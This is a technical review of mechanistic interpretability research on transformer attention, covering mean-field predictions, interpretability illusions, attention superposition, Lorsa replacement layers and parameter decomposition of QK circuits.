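The low scores for duplicate-token heads make sense, because the token types are enough to determine which tokens match. Where an induction head attends also depends on token order, which the mean field leaves out. The induction circuit therefore combines a previous-token head that is predictable on average with an induction head that isn't.

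The averages can get a low score and still poorly predict a head's attention in a particular text, because the errors in individual texts cancel when averaged over many texts. For example, a previous-token head attends almost entirely to one token, while the mean field spreads attention over every type present. The rule "attend to the previous token" would predict this head's attention much better.

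A head with a high score can still follow a simple rule. Three of the position-dependent heads attend mostly to the first token, and the query's position alone explains between 91% and 99.6% of the variation in how much they do. A short formula could therefore describe this variation well, even though word types can't.

The scores reflect both where a head attends and what it copies. For the name movers, the departure came more from the information the attended tokens carried in that context than from unusual attention. The reverse was true for the induction heads, so they are the clearer case of a QK circuit that depends on context.

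The averages work much better early in training than later. In three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, Adler and colleagues replaced all the heads' outputs with mean-field predictions for the 1,000 most common query types, which cover about two thirds of the text. This made almost no difference during roughly the first 100 training steps. After about 100 billion tokens of training, the same replacement multiplied perplexity by about 12 to 17 in two Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B. The replacement averages both the attention and what the heads copy, so some of that increase comes from the OV circuits.

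### When a simplified head stops matching the model

A description can match a model almost perfectly on familiar data and still be wrong about new data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers trained to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a head in the second layer attends to the most recent unclosed opening bracket.

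The researchers collected the head's queries and keys on 1,000 training strings and kept only the few directions along which they varied most. With four directions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of strings with familiar structures. On strings with new structures, the original performed almost perfectly, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Replacing queries and keys with the nearest of a few typical examples caused similar problems. The simplified versions kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original needed for unfamiliar strings.

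Another simplification gave all the attention to the highest-scoring token. The simplified model matched the original on new structures but was slightly more accurate on strings nested more than ten deep. On those strings, the original sometimes attended most to the correct bracket but gave too much attention to others. Someone relying on the simplified model would have overestimated how well the original handles deeper nesting.

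The researchers found the same problem in models trained to predict Java code. It was worst for names that had appeared earlier in the code. After they simplified one induction-like head, the model's predictions for such names matched the original model's 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% of the time in other programming languages. They found no clear gap for more deeply nested Java, so the size of the problem depends on how the new data differ from the training data.

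The newer work on language models doesn't fully address this warning. Researchers derived the word-pattern rules from the same kind of web text they used to test them. Hayes and colleagues used six question-answering tests as unfamiliar data, and replacing 30 to 40% of the heads with programs caused little loss in performance. But these tests measure the model's answers, not whether the programs still predict attention. Deleting the same heads gave nearly the same results until about half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Mean-field predictions do carry over between web text, Wikipedia articles and books published before 1919, but they concern the average representation of each word type, not attention in a particular text.

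A program can also pass a replacement test without being useful for prediction, or fail the test and still be useful. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that certain attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which models would follow a hierarchical rule on new ones, even though causal tests suggested that the patterns suppressed this behaviour. The study therefore proposes judging explanations by how well they predict behaviour on unseen data, alongside the usual causal tests.

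*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing the warning, though only in small models trained on single tasks. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The method rewrites a model's weights as a program in which each QK circuit becomes a set of tables of tokens and positions. It then removes and simplifies parts while checking that the program still matches the model's answers on at least 90% of inputs. For a model that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced a program of 16,201,616 lines to three.

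In a model trained to copy strings without repeated tokens, the method automatically recovered the standard induction mechanism, with one line for the previous-token step and another for the matching step. Unlike a list of feature pairs, these two lines apply to every string the model can copy.

The models had trained on inputs of fewer than 50 tokens, and the researchers compared them with their programs on inputs of up to 150. Among the models that handled longer inputs correctly, the method worked for all eight algorithmic tasks and for nine of 14 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. It failed for all six tasks and languages where the models didn't generalise to longer inputs. However, the researchers had also used inputs of up to 150 tokens to simplify the programs, so this was an easier test of the explanations than the one with brackets, even though the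 longer inputs were new to the models.

Huang and colleagues haven't tried the method on language models. They doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, because its training text is so varied, but they think one might describe how a model performs a particular algorithmic task.

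## Is a single head the right thing to explain?

Feature pairs, rules and programs explain one head at a time, which works only if each head does a complete job. If several heads share a job, no single QK circuit contains the full reason why information moved from one token to another. The attention superposition hypothesis is that a layer can spread each attention unit over several heads, so 12 heads could hold far more than 12 units, much as a residual stream can store more features than it has dimensions. Researchers have built toy models that do this, and have trained new networks to recover such units from real models.

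### Two heads that cancel out

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* presented the first toy model. The researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which patterns called skip-trigrams were more common than chance. For example, "0 … 1 → 4" means that if 0 occurred earlier and the current token is 1, the next token is likely to be 4. All the patterns began with the same token, so the right prediction depended on the current one.

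A single head can't handle several such patterns, because its OV circuit doesn't depend on the token the head is attending from. The same limitation produces "keep … in bay" in one-layer models. When there were more patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explains how a simpler model with two heads solves the problem. The first head attends to the current token and predicts the next one as if 0 had occurred. The second head attends to 0 if it is present and writes nothing. If 0 is absent, the second head attends to the current token and writes the opposite of what the first head writes. With made-up numbers, these are the contributions to the score for 4 when the current token is 1:

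| | First head | Second head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 occurred earlier | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| 0 did not occur | +5 | −5 | 0 |

Explaining either head alone would be misleading. The first head seems to follow the rule "4 comes after 1", which is wrong whenever 0 is absent. The second head copies nothing from 0, and attending there only stops it from cancelling the first head. A QK attribution would correctly show that the second head attends to 0 because of a feature for 0, but a reader would naturally assume that it copies something from there.

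In trained models, the two roles are less neatly divided, and each head handles some of the patterns. After working out the algorithm, the researchers were no longer sure that "attention head superposition" was the best name for it. The task also forces the model to use several heads, because the patterns conflict over a shared token. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* therefore proposed a version without that conflict.

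### Five units in two heads

In January 2024, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly described a more abstract toy model in Anthropic's research notes. They began with five attention units, each with its own attention patterns and fixed OV matrix. For each example, they filled a residual stream with random numbers, generated a random attention pattern for each unit, and calculated the units' combined output. They then trained a model to produce the same output with only two heads.

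The model learns a table of numbers $m_{h,i}$ that specifies how much of unit $i$ goes into head $h$. It uses this table to mix the five attention patterns $A_i$ into two, and uses it again to mix the five OV matrices $O_i$ into two. If $X$ is the residual stream, with one row per token, the two heads together write

$$\sum_h \Big(\sum_i m_{h,i} A_i\Big) X \Big(\sum_j m_{h,j} O_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} (m_i \cdot m_j)\, A_i X O_j$$

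where $m_i$ is the pair of numbers for unit $i$. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, follows in both the model and the target. The terms with $i = j$ are the correct ones. In every other term, information comes from where one unit attends but goes through another unit's OV matrix. These terms are interference.

When the researchers plotted the five pairs of numbers as points, the arrangement strongly resembled the regular shapes that features form in earlier toy models of superposition. Suppose the points form a regular pentagon. The table is then:

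| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Head 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

Now suppose only unit 2 attends anywhere. Head 1 applies unit 2's OV matrix with a strength of 0.31 × 0.31, or about 0.10, and unit 1's with a strength of 0.31. Head 2 applies unit 2's OV matrix with the remaining strength of about 0.90. Someone who looked only at head 1 would conclude that this attention serves unit 1. A QK attribution for head 1 could explain its attention perfectly and still give the wrong idea of what the attention is for.

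The researchers tended to see superposition only when the OV matrices were sparse, with mostly zero entries. This is probably because, in the equation, interference does harm only if the attended token contains something that the wrong unit would copy, which is rare when each unit copies very little.

The model is given its attention patterns and doesn't compute them, so it has no QK circuits or softmax. It can also give a head negative attention weights, which a real head can't have. It shows that two heads can reproduce most of what five units do if the heads can form the right mixed patterns, but it doesn't show that real QK circuits can form those patterns.

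### What a layer writes

If heads are the wrong units, the most convenient way to find better ones is to train a sparse autoencoder on an attention layer's output, as Kissane and colleagues did for GPT-2 Small. Because the autoencoder is trained only on the heads' combined output, it can find a feature whether one head or several produced it.

Jermyn and colleagues added these autoencoders to attribution graphs that already used cross-layer transcoders. The new graphs showed the layer and token at which attention had written something, whereas earlier graphs had summed over both. This was moderately useful, but less than the researchers had expected, because they could often have guessed the new features from the old graph.

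An attention-output feature also doesn't explain why the layer wrote it. Each head's contribution to the feature changes from prompt to prompt, and the feature's activations show only where information arrived. Finding where the information came from requires going back to the original heads and their attention patterns.

### Mixing existing attention patterns

Multi-token transcoders connect each feature to both ends of the movement. An encoder detects a feature $f$ at each source token with strength $e_f(x_k)$. The transcoder then moves the feature with a mixture of the attention patterns from the layer's heads, and a decoder writes it at the destination. The strength of the feature when it arrives at token $q$ is

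$$z_f(q) = \sum_k \Big(\sum_h \ell_{f,h}\, A^h_{q,k}\Big)\, e_f(x_k)$$

where $\ell_{f,h}$ is a learned number that gives the share of head $h$ in moving feature $f$. This is the same kind of mixing as in the toy model, so the success of these transcoders is an indirect test of attention superposition.

Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s. The induction features mostly used known induction heads, and several often had nearly identical mixtures of heads. Other features attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, and the researchers don't know why.

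For comparison, the researchers trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features per token (L0) to reach the same error. Its features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. The researchers called this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

Duplicated work could account for part of the difference. If two induction heads both copy surnames, an ordinary feature can use both, while the restricted version needs a separate feature for each head. This doubles the L0 even though each head makes sense by itself. The unrelated tokens fit better with heads that mix several jobs than with duplication, because a combination of mixed heads can cancel the attention that one job doesn't need.

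### Are where and what separate?

Elhage and colleagues showed that the QK and OV circuits can be studied separately, but a model may still tend to use certain attention patterns for certain information. Jermyn and colleagues tested this by training an autoencoder to find features without regard to how attention moves them, then training a one-head decoder to move those features.

The resulting features were much harder to interpret than those of either multi-token transcoder. Many attended broadly or mixed several meanings. With very few active features, this version had somewhat lower error than the one-head transcoder, but with more, its error was about the same or substantially higher. In a less formal comparison, transcoder features looked only slightly cleaner than ordinary autoencoder features moved by whichever head carried them most. These results suggest that where a layer attends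 and what it copies are coupled, so a good unit should include both.

A unit might also span several layers. The researchers chose layers 4 and 10 of the 18-layer model because these had the clearest induction heads, and trained autoencoders on the value vectors of all the heads in each. A single autoencoder for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same overall error.

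They took this as significant evidence that attention uses representations shared across layers. But much of the residual stream's content at layer 4 may still be there at layer 10. A feature that persists would appear in the value vectors of both layers, and the joint autoencoder could describe it once instead of twice. Using fewer features therefore shows that the layers have information in common, but not that they move it to the same places for the same reasons.

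Multi-token transcoders also leave the QK circuit unexplained, because they take the model's attention patterns as given. Each feature's pattern mixes patterns that have already gone through separate softmaxes, so there is no single score to split into feature pairs. Jermyn and colleagues used QK diagonalization to study what determines where a head attends, with the limited success already described.

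### Replacing the whole layer

Explaining the choice requires units with QK circuits of their own. Jermyn and colleagues had tried this first, with what they call an attention replacement layer. This is a layer with many more heads than the original, trained to produce the same output from the same input. To keep each head simple, they added a penalty based on the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. For each head, the penalty is

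$$\big(\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_*\big)^\beta, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

where $W_{OV}$ is the matrix of the OV circuit. The range for $\beta$ makes the penalty favour separate heads for unrelated rules and a single head for one broad rule. Suppose a layer has 16 unrelated skip-trigrams, each of which adds 1 to both norms. With $\beta = 0.75$, putting them all in one head costs $(16 \times 16)^{0.75} = 64$, while 16 separate heads cost 1 each, or 16 in total.

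An induction rule is different because any way of matching can go with any kind of copied content. If the rule uses 16 directions for matching and 16 for copying, one head again counts as 64. Splitting it into rank-1 heads takes one for each of the 256 combinations, and together they count as 256.

The researchers found some heads for specific skip-trigrams and others that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. They thought the most likely reason was that they hadn't optimised the training well. They had many settings to choose from and no clear measure for comparing the results. They still thought the approach could probably work, though not easily.

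### Thousands of units with one output each

In April 2025, He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, introduced a replacement layer that was easier to train. It is called Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. Each Lorsa unit works like an attention head, except that it reads one number from each token and writes in one fixed direction. For unit $i$ at token $q$, the strength of the output is

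$$z^i_q = \sum_k A^i_{q,k}\, (w^i_v \cdot x_k)$$

where $w^i_v$ is the direction the unit reads and $A^i$ is its own attention pattern. Only the $K$ units with the largest $z$ are active at each token. As OpenMOSS, the research team behind the method, writes it, the layer's output is the sum of the units' output directions $w^i_o$ weighted by their strengths. Training minimises the difference between this sum and the original layer's output.

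He and colleagues trained Lorsa on every layer of two models:

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in an original layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Units sharing each QK circuit | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, relative to the original layer | 8 times | 8 times |

The units share QK circuits to save memory and computation, because a full-size QK circuit has far more parameters than a unit's reading and writing directions. All the units in a group therefore have the same attention pattern and differ only in what they read and where they write it. This means a Lorsa layer in Pythia has 96 attention patterns to explain, rather than 6,000.

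The units in a group often do related but distinct things, though in some groups they have no clear relation to one another. The QK circuit of such a group may follow several rules, as a polysemantic head's does.

### What Lorsa units do

One unit in layer 5 of Pythia applies the standard induction rule, but only for the word "you". To find the features that control its attention, He and colleagues removed features from the input one at a time and measured how much the attention pattern changed. The most important features were "the current token is X" on the query side, and "the previous token was X" and "the current token is 'you'" on the key side. X included words that often come before "you", such as "with", "thank" and "do".

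Other units match types of heads described in earlier research, including name movers, copy suppression heads and attention sinks. In the conference version of the study, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) add "subtoken induction heads", which work with characters instead of whole tokens.

In Llama, given "36+62=", three units bring information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and another to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three more units identify 62 in the same way. But these units don't each have a single, simple function. When Llama adds, one of them responds if the second number ends in 2. When Llama subtracts, the same unit responds if the smaller number ends in 2, and when Llama multiplies, it responds if the second number is 2 or 12.

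The arithmetic example is also weaker evidence about attention than it may seem, because the researchers display each token's contribution to $z$, which is its attention weight multiplied by the number the unit reads from it. A unit that responds only to numbers from 27 to 43 might attend only to those numbers, or it might attend to any first number and read zero from those outside the range. In the second case, the selection would happen on the OV side, and the QK circuit would have a much simpler rule.

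The researchers compared Lorsa with autoencoders of the same size by asking GPT-4o to describe what Lorsa units and autoencoder features respond to, then to predict their behaviour from those descriptions. Lorsa did better in six of 24 comparisons, worse in three, and about the same in 15. Most Lorsa units and most autoencoder features were inactive. OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, a software library with a record of the team's work, describes a later study that identified low-rank structure in attention outputs as the key cause of inactive features.

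### Do the new QK circuits have to be large?

He et al. would have preferred one-dimensional QK circuits, which would reduce each attention score to a single product. But reconstruction quality dropped severely when they made the circuits smaller than the original heads' 64 dimensions. They kept the number of parameters fixed, so making the circuits smaller also meant using more of them. Quality also fell sharply when they used fewer QK circuits than the original layer had heads.

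This result weighs somewhat against the idea that most attention units have a QK rank between 2 and 6. If they did, a larger number of 16-dimensional circuits should do at least as well as 64-dimensional ones. The result isn't conclusive, because several units still share each circuit and may need different dimensions of it. Small circuits could also be harder to train. He and colleagues suggest that some units may need many dimensions, since induction has to match many different "previous token was X" features.

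In another experiment, Lorsa reproduced the layer's output almost as well with copies of the original heads' QK circuits as with circuits it learned. It left 11.3% of the variation in the output unexplained when its QK circuits started from random values, and 12.4% when the researchers fixed them to the copies. They concluded that Lorsa learns something the original circuits don't contain. But the difference is small, so the low error is weak evidence that the learned circuits are closer to the layer's true units.

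### How many heads does a unit use?

He and colleagues also worked out how much each original head contributes to each Lorsa unit in Pythia. They then counted the smallest number of heads that together account for more than 90% of the unit:

| Original heads needed | Share of units |
|---|---|
| One | about 1/2 |
| Two | about 1/4 |
| Three | about 1/8 |
| More than three | about 1/8 |

By this count, about half of the units are spread over several heads. Elsewhere, the paper gives that share as about 25%, counting only units that need three or more heads.

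Either figure is consistent with attention superposition, but a unit that draws on several heads may still be visible when each head is studied separately. The "you" unit is split almost equally between two heads in layer 5, and both are induction heads, so someone who studied either one alone would find the right rule. The unit is spread over two heads because they do similar work, much like the duplication that could have helped the ordinary multi-token transcoders.

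### Graphs that include the choice of where to look

In February 2026, OpenMOSS combined Lorsa units for the attention layers with transcoders for the MLPs. The team calls the result a complete replacement model because sparse, potentially interpretable parts replace both the attention and the MLP in every layer. Two months later, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone could use such a model on Neuronpedia to generate attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model.

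The replacement parts belong to a release called Llama Scope 2. The dictionary shown in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* is named "lorsa-16k-k64", which indicates about 16,000 units in a layer, with 64 active per token. In a graph, each active Lorsa unit is its own node. Selecting one shows the features that contributed most to its attention, first separately and then as pairs of a query feature and a key feature.

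Unlike the original attribution graphs, which froze attention, these graphs let a reader follow information through a Lorsa unit and then look up why that unit attended to the token the information came from. Each unit has one attention pattern, so its attention scores can be split into contributions from feature pairs even if the behavior was spread across several of the original heads.

But the feature pairs explain the attention of the replacement, not of Qwen3. In the method He and colleagues describe, Lorsa is trained only to match a layer's output, so a unit could copy the right information from the right token and still attend there for different reasons than the original heads do. One could check this by suppressing a Lorsa unit's top query feature in the original model and measuring whether the corresponding heads attend less to that token.

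It is also unclear how well the method can trace attention through several layers. In a two-layer transformer, He and colleagues got a clean graph of induction, in which one unit's output helped determine another's attention, but their early attempts to find Lorsa units that work together this way in larger models failed.

### Units that are too narrow

Luger and colleagues object that Lorsa, multi-token transcoders and attention-output autoencoders all give each unit a single output direction. This can separate the unrelated jobs of a polysemantic head, because the head usually writes something different for each. It can also recover a job spread over several heads, because their contributions add up in one direction. But a head that copies whatever it attends to needs many output directions, so these methods split it into many units, although it may be better understood as doing one thing.

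The units that He and colleagues list show this. Separate units in Pythia perform induction for "ve", for surnames, for abbreviations, for words after "and" or "with", and for Italian. Three units in layer 6 are all labeled "abbreviations in parentheses". A QK attribution for any one of these units would be correct but narrow, and it wouldn't show that the units are instances of the same rule.

Grouping similar units may not solve the problem, because there may be no natural place to draw the boundaries. Jermyn and colleagues grouped their transcoder features by how they mixed the heads' patterns. They thought they might find many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for induction, but group sizes varied smoothly from small to large. The same was true of features from the two-layer autoencoder. Copying therefore seems to range from very specific to very general, with no fixed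 number of output directions.

Luger and colleagues also note that the learned QK circuits are still high-rank, so the long lists of feature pairs described earlier remain a problem even if Lorsa finds the right units.

### Still no confirmed case

In April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues reported "significant evidence of attention superposition". In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, an Anthropic group that included Jermyn, wrote that they suspected attention superposition but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". The two statements are compatible because the earlier evidence came from comparing how well different methods reconstruct a layer, not from tracing a particular behaviour through several heads.

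Luger and colleagues set a demanding standard for an example, wanting a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when one looks at a few heads together. The boundary heads that Gurnee and colleagues studied don't qualify, because each makes sense on its own even though the model needs several of them. Another possible example would be a job visible only in the weak attention of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when it attends strongly.

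Some researchers use "attention superposition" more loosely. OpenMOSS describes the 2024 Othello study as an example of "Attention Superposition in the wild" because several heads contributed to the same feature. He et al. also cite polysemantic heads and the fact that researchers have been unable to interpret most heads in GPT-2. This evidence doesn't meet the stricter standard, because several heads can contribute to a feature by doing the same job, and one head can do unrelated jobs without sharing any of them with other heads. Some of the weight parts described in the next section also span several heads, and there too the heads could either duplicate or complement one another.

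The one-head transcoders come closest to meeting the standard, since they attended more often between unrelated tokens, which duplication doesn't easily explain. Researchers could test for attention superposition directly by taking Lorsa units that need four or more heads and looking at each head's attention on the texts that activate the unit. If every head attends to the relevant token for an obvious reason, the heads duplicate each other. If the heads also attend to other tokens, and their outputs from those tokens cancel, the unit would be a real case of attention superposition.

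Luger and colleagues suggest first applying these methods to simpler cases, a few early heads whose behaviour researchers already know. The line-width head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, should separate into line breaks, years and long words. If a method divided that head differently, there would be little reason to trust the units it finds in heads whose behaviour nobody knows.

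## Can an attention layer's weights be split into interpretable parts?

A Lorsa layer only imitates the original attention layer, so it may attend for different reasons. Splitting the original layer's own weights avoids this problem because the parts add up to the matrices the model uses. In May 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and elsewhere did this for an entire small language model, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which they described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. The paper's October 2026 version reports the same results for attention.

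### Removing parts in any combination

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 parts plus a small remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each part reads its input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. Unlike singular vectors, these directions don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more parts than the matrix's rank, so a matrix can be split in infinitely many ways. The method looks for a split in which only a few parts are necessary on any given token.

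A separate network predicts the causal importance $g_c$ of each part at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the researchers multiply each part by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

A part with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The model's predictions should stay about the same for every choice of the numbers $r_c$. Testing every choice is impossible, so the researchers train on random choices and on choices that an optimiser selects to change the predictions as much as possible. They also penalise high importance, with an extra penalty for parts that are important often. The extra penalty favours splitting a part that does two unrelated jobs.

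This test is stricter than checking that the model still works without any of the unimportant parts. Suppose two parts add 5 and −5 to the same output. Removing only one of them changes the output, so both count as important, even though removing both changes nothing. The stricter test also prevents memorisation. Without it, the method could create a separate part for each training text and mark all the others as unimportant for that text. Such parts would reproduce the model's outputs without showing how it computes them, but the outputs would change if some of the supposedly unimportant parts stayed on.

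The prompt "The princess lost" shows how much difference this makes. The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers searched for a small set of parts that could predict "her" with everything else removed, and found six that gave it a probability of 0.895. But when an optimiser set the strengths of the other parts to attack this prediction, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search designed to withstand such attacks kept 150 parts, and with those, the probability under attack was 0.443. The six parts are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out most of what the model does, including whatever suppresses competing predictions.

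### From toy models to a language model

Earlier versions of the approach were difficult to apply to language models. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) split a network into components, each as large as the network, and used gradients to estimate which ones mattered. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the smaller rank-1 parts and tested which ones mattered by removing them at random, but only on toy models.

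In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended that method to attention. They trained a two-layer model, with one head per layer, on sequences of random tokens in which a marker appeared twice. The model had to predict the token that followed the first marker. The decomposition recovered the standard induction circuit, with one query part and one key part in each layer. A single pair is enough here because the second head only has to find the token after a marker, whereas an ordinary induction head has to match many different words.

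The decomposed model's outputs were almost identical to the original's, but its attention pattern in the first layer was noticeably different. A method trained to preserve outputs can therefore change where a head attends if the change doesn't affect the output. VPD also trains on outputs, so it has the same weakness. Christensen and Smith point out that a head stays active even when all its query and key parts are removed, because its scores all become zero and the softmax then spreads its attention evenly. A head with no important QK parts may still be contributing an average over the text.

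VPD's main advantage over transcoders is that it can't add computations that the original architecture couldn't perform. A larger transcoder often splits a broad feature into several narrow ones. In the Goodfire study, the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary, but VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts when given anywhere from half to four times the usual number.

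### The QK circuit as pairs of parts

A layer's query matrix stacks the query matrices of all its heads, and its key matrix does the same for keys. One part can therefore write to the queries or keys of several heads, though it reads the same direction for all of them. Write $u^h_c$ for the slice of $u_c$ that belongs to head $h$. Leaving out the remainders, the head's matrices are

$$W_Q^h = \sum_c u^h_{Q,c}\, v_{Q,c}^\top, \qquad W_K^h = \sum_{c'} u^h_{K,c'}\, v_{K,c'}^\top$$

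and multiplying them gives

$$W_{QK}^h = W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h = \sum_{c,c'} v_{Q,c}\, \big(u^{h\top}_{Q,c}\, u^h_{K,c'}\big)\, v_{K,c'}^\top$$

Each term combines one query part with one key part. The number in brackets measures how well the outputs of the two parts line up in that head. The model uses rotary embeddings, so this number also depends on the distance between the tokens. Before scaling, the attention score is

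$$s^h(q,k) = \sum_{c,c'} \big(v_{Q,c}^\top x_q\big)\big(u^{h\top}_{Q,c}\, R^{\,k-q}\, u^h_{K,c'}\big)\big(v_{K,c'}^\top x_k\big)$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the normalised residual streams. The term for one pair is its data-dependent interaction strength. It shows how much the pair adds to the score for two particular tokens, much like a term in a QK attribution.

The static interaction strength describes the pair independently of any particular text. It is the middle factor multiplied by the lengths of the two reading directions. Without those lengths, doubling $v_c$ and halving $u_c$ would change the measure without changing the part. The signs are ambiguous in the same way, so the researchers take each sign from the part's average activation on tokens where it is important. This gives a curve for each pair and head that shows how the interaction changes with distance.

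To compare heads, the researchers standardise each head's interactions by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This shows which pairs stand out within a head but not how sharply the head attends, because doubling all of a head's scores would concentrate its attention without changing the standardised values.

### What the parts in one layer do

The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads of 128 dimensions. VPD split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were in use and 205 were important on an average token. The researchers focused on the attention half of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0). That half uses 15 query parts and 48 key parts.

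That makes 720 pairs per head, a table small enough for a person to inspect. With only these parts, no head's QK matrix can exceed rank 15, although each head has 128 dimensions. If larger models were similar, high rank would be less of an obstacle than it has seemed. But of the four layers, layer 1 uses the fewest parts, so it may be unusually simple.

Many of the parts have clear triggers. One query part is active on linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one key part on line breaks and end-of-text markers. Some respond to position, including two query parts that are active just after the first token of a text, which the automatic labels had missed. The researchers traced three behaviours, the last of which involves two pairs:

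| Behaviour | Query part | Key part | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the previous token | Almost always active | Almost always active | Strongest in head 1, weaker in most others |
| Looking at the last punctuation mark or line break | Almost always active | Punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words | Nearly all, at different distances |
| Detecting "it is" | Linking verbs | "it" | Mainly 3, and some 5 |
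| Detecting "there is" | Linking verbs | "there", "here" and "it" | Mainly 3, and some 5 |

### The previous token

Head 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several other heads in the layer also attend more to recent tokens. The researchers suspected that this came from the two largest parts, a query part that is important on 96.7% of tokens and a key part that is important on 99.8%. In head 1 and several others, these two parts interact strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at long ones.

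Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query part had no visible effect. The same query part also interacts with other key parts, so this result doesn't single out the pair. But when the researchers subtracted only this pair's contribution from the scores, attention to recent tokens collapsed in all the heads that had shown it, which is good evidence that the pair produces the behaviour.

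Since both parts are active on almost every token, the pair responds mainly to the distance between tokens, much like the previous-token head in Gemma 7B. A QK attribution might leave such a rule in the bias terms, whereas VPD represents it with one part on the query side and one on the key side.

The heads don't seem to be redundant. The researchers found that the directions the heads' OV circuits read from the residual stream overlap about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less. The directions they write to overlap about as much as chance, or slightly more. These differences from chance are small, but they suggest that the heads share a rule for where to attend and read different information from there.

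Anyone who looked at head 1 alone would recognise a previous-token head, so this isn't yet an example of attention superposition in the strict sense. VPD's training also favours parts that span heads. The penalty for a part is the same whether it affects one head or six, so if several heads read the same direction on the same tokens, one shared part is penalised less than several separate ones. A part that spans heads therefore shows that they read the same thing, but not that they depend on each other.

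### The last punctuation mark or line break

The second behaviour pairs the same query part with a different key part, which is important on 16% of tokens. This key part responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and". In most heads the two parts interact most strongly some distance back, so a comma may need to be several tokens away before the pair raises its score much.

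Head 4 can attend to boundaries many tokens back, heads 0 and 5 to those a few tokens back, and head 2 only to very recent ones. When the current token is a boundary, head 1 attends more to that token itself. Head 3 seems to attend to a narrower set of boundaries, though its role is less clear.

To test the account, the researchers compared the attention patterns that this pair would produce alone with the real ones. The pair contributed substantially to attention on full stops, commas and line breaks in most heads. The researchers don't report removing the pair, so the evidence is weaker than for the previous token. In some heads, the real patterns put less attention on distant boundaries than the pair alone would, perhaps because other pairs compete with it.

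One possible use is closing brackets. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The important layer-1 parts included the always-active query part at "v" and two parts at "<", the always-active key part and the boundary part. Removing the layer's important output parts at "v" lowered the probability of ">" to 0.015. The information layer 1 brings to "v" is therefore essential here, but the test doesn't separate the boundary pair's contribution from the previous-token pair's.

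### "It is" and "there is"

The third behaviour depends more on what the current token is. The query part for linking verbs is strongly active on most of them, but it is usually important only after words such as "it", "there" or "here". In "she is" or "they are", it can be just as active but unimportant.

The difference arises because the attention score multiplies the activations of query and key parts. Suppose the query part has an activation of 4 on "is", the key part for "it" has an activation of 3 on "it", and their interaction at that distance is 0.5. The pair then adds 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 6 to the score for "it". If the earlier word is "she" instead, the key part's activation might be 0, so the pair adds 0. If no other key part matches either, removing the query part changes no score. Because a query part can affect the output only by changing attention, the output then stays the same even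 though the query part was strongly active.

Similarly, a key part on "there" matters only if a later token has a query that matches it. The network that predicts importance receives the whole text as input, so it can mark "there" as important because "is" comes next. A person looking only at the text up to "there" couldn't tell that it was important.

The two key parts overlap. The one for "it" responds to that word in any role, while the other responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". In "make it probable", only the first pair directs attention to "it". The layer copies much of the same information from both kinds of word, since the same four value parts are most likely to be important alongside them.

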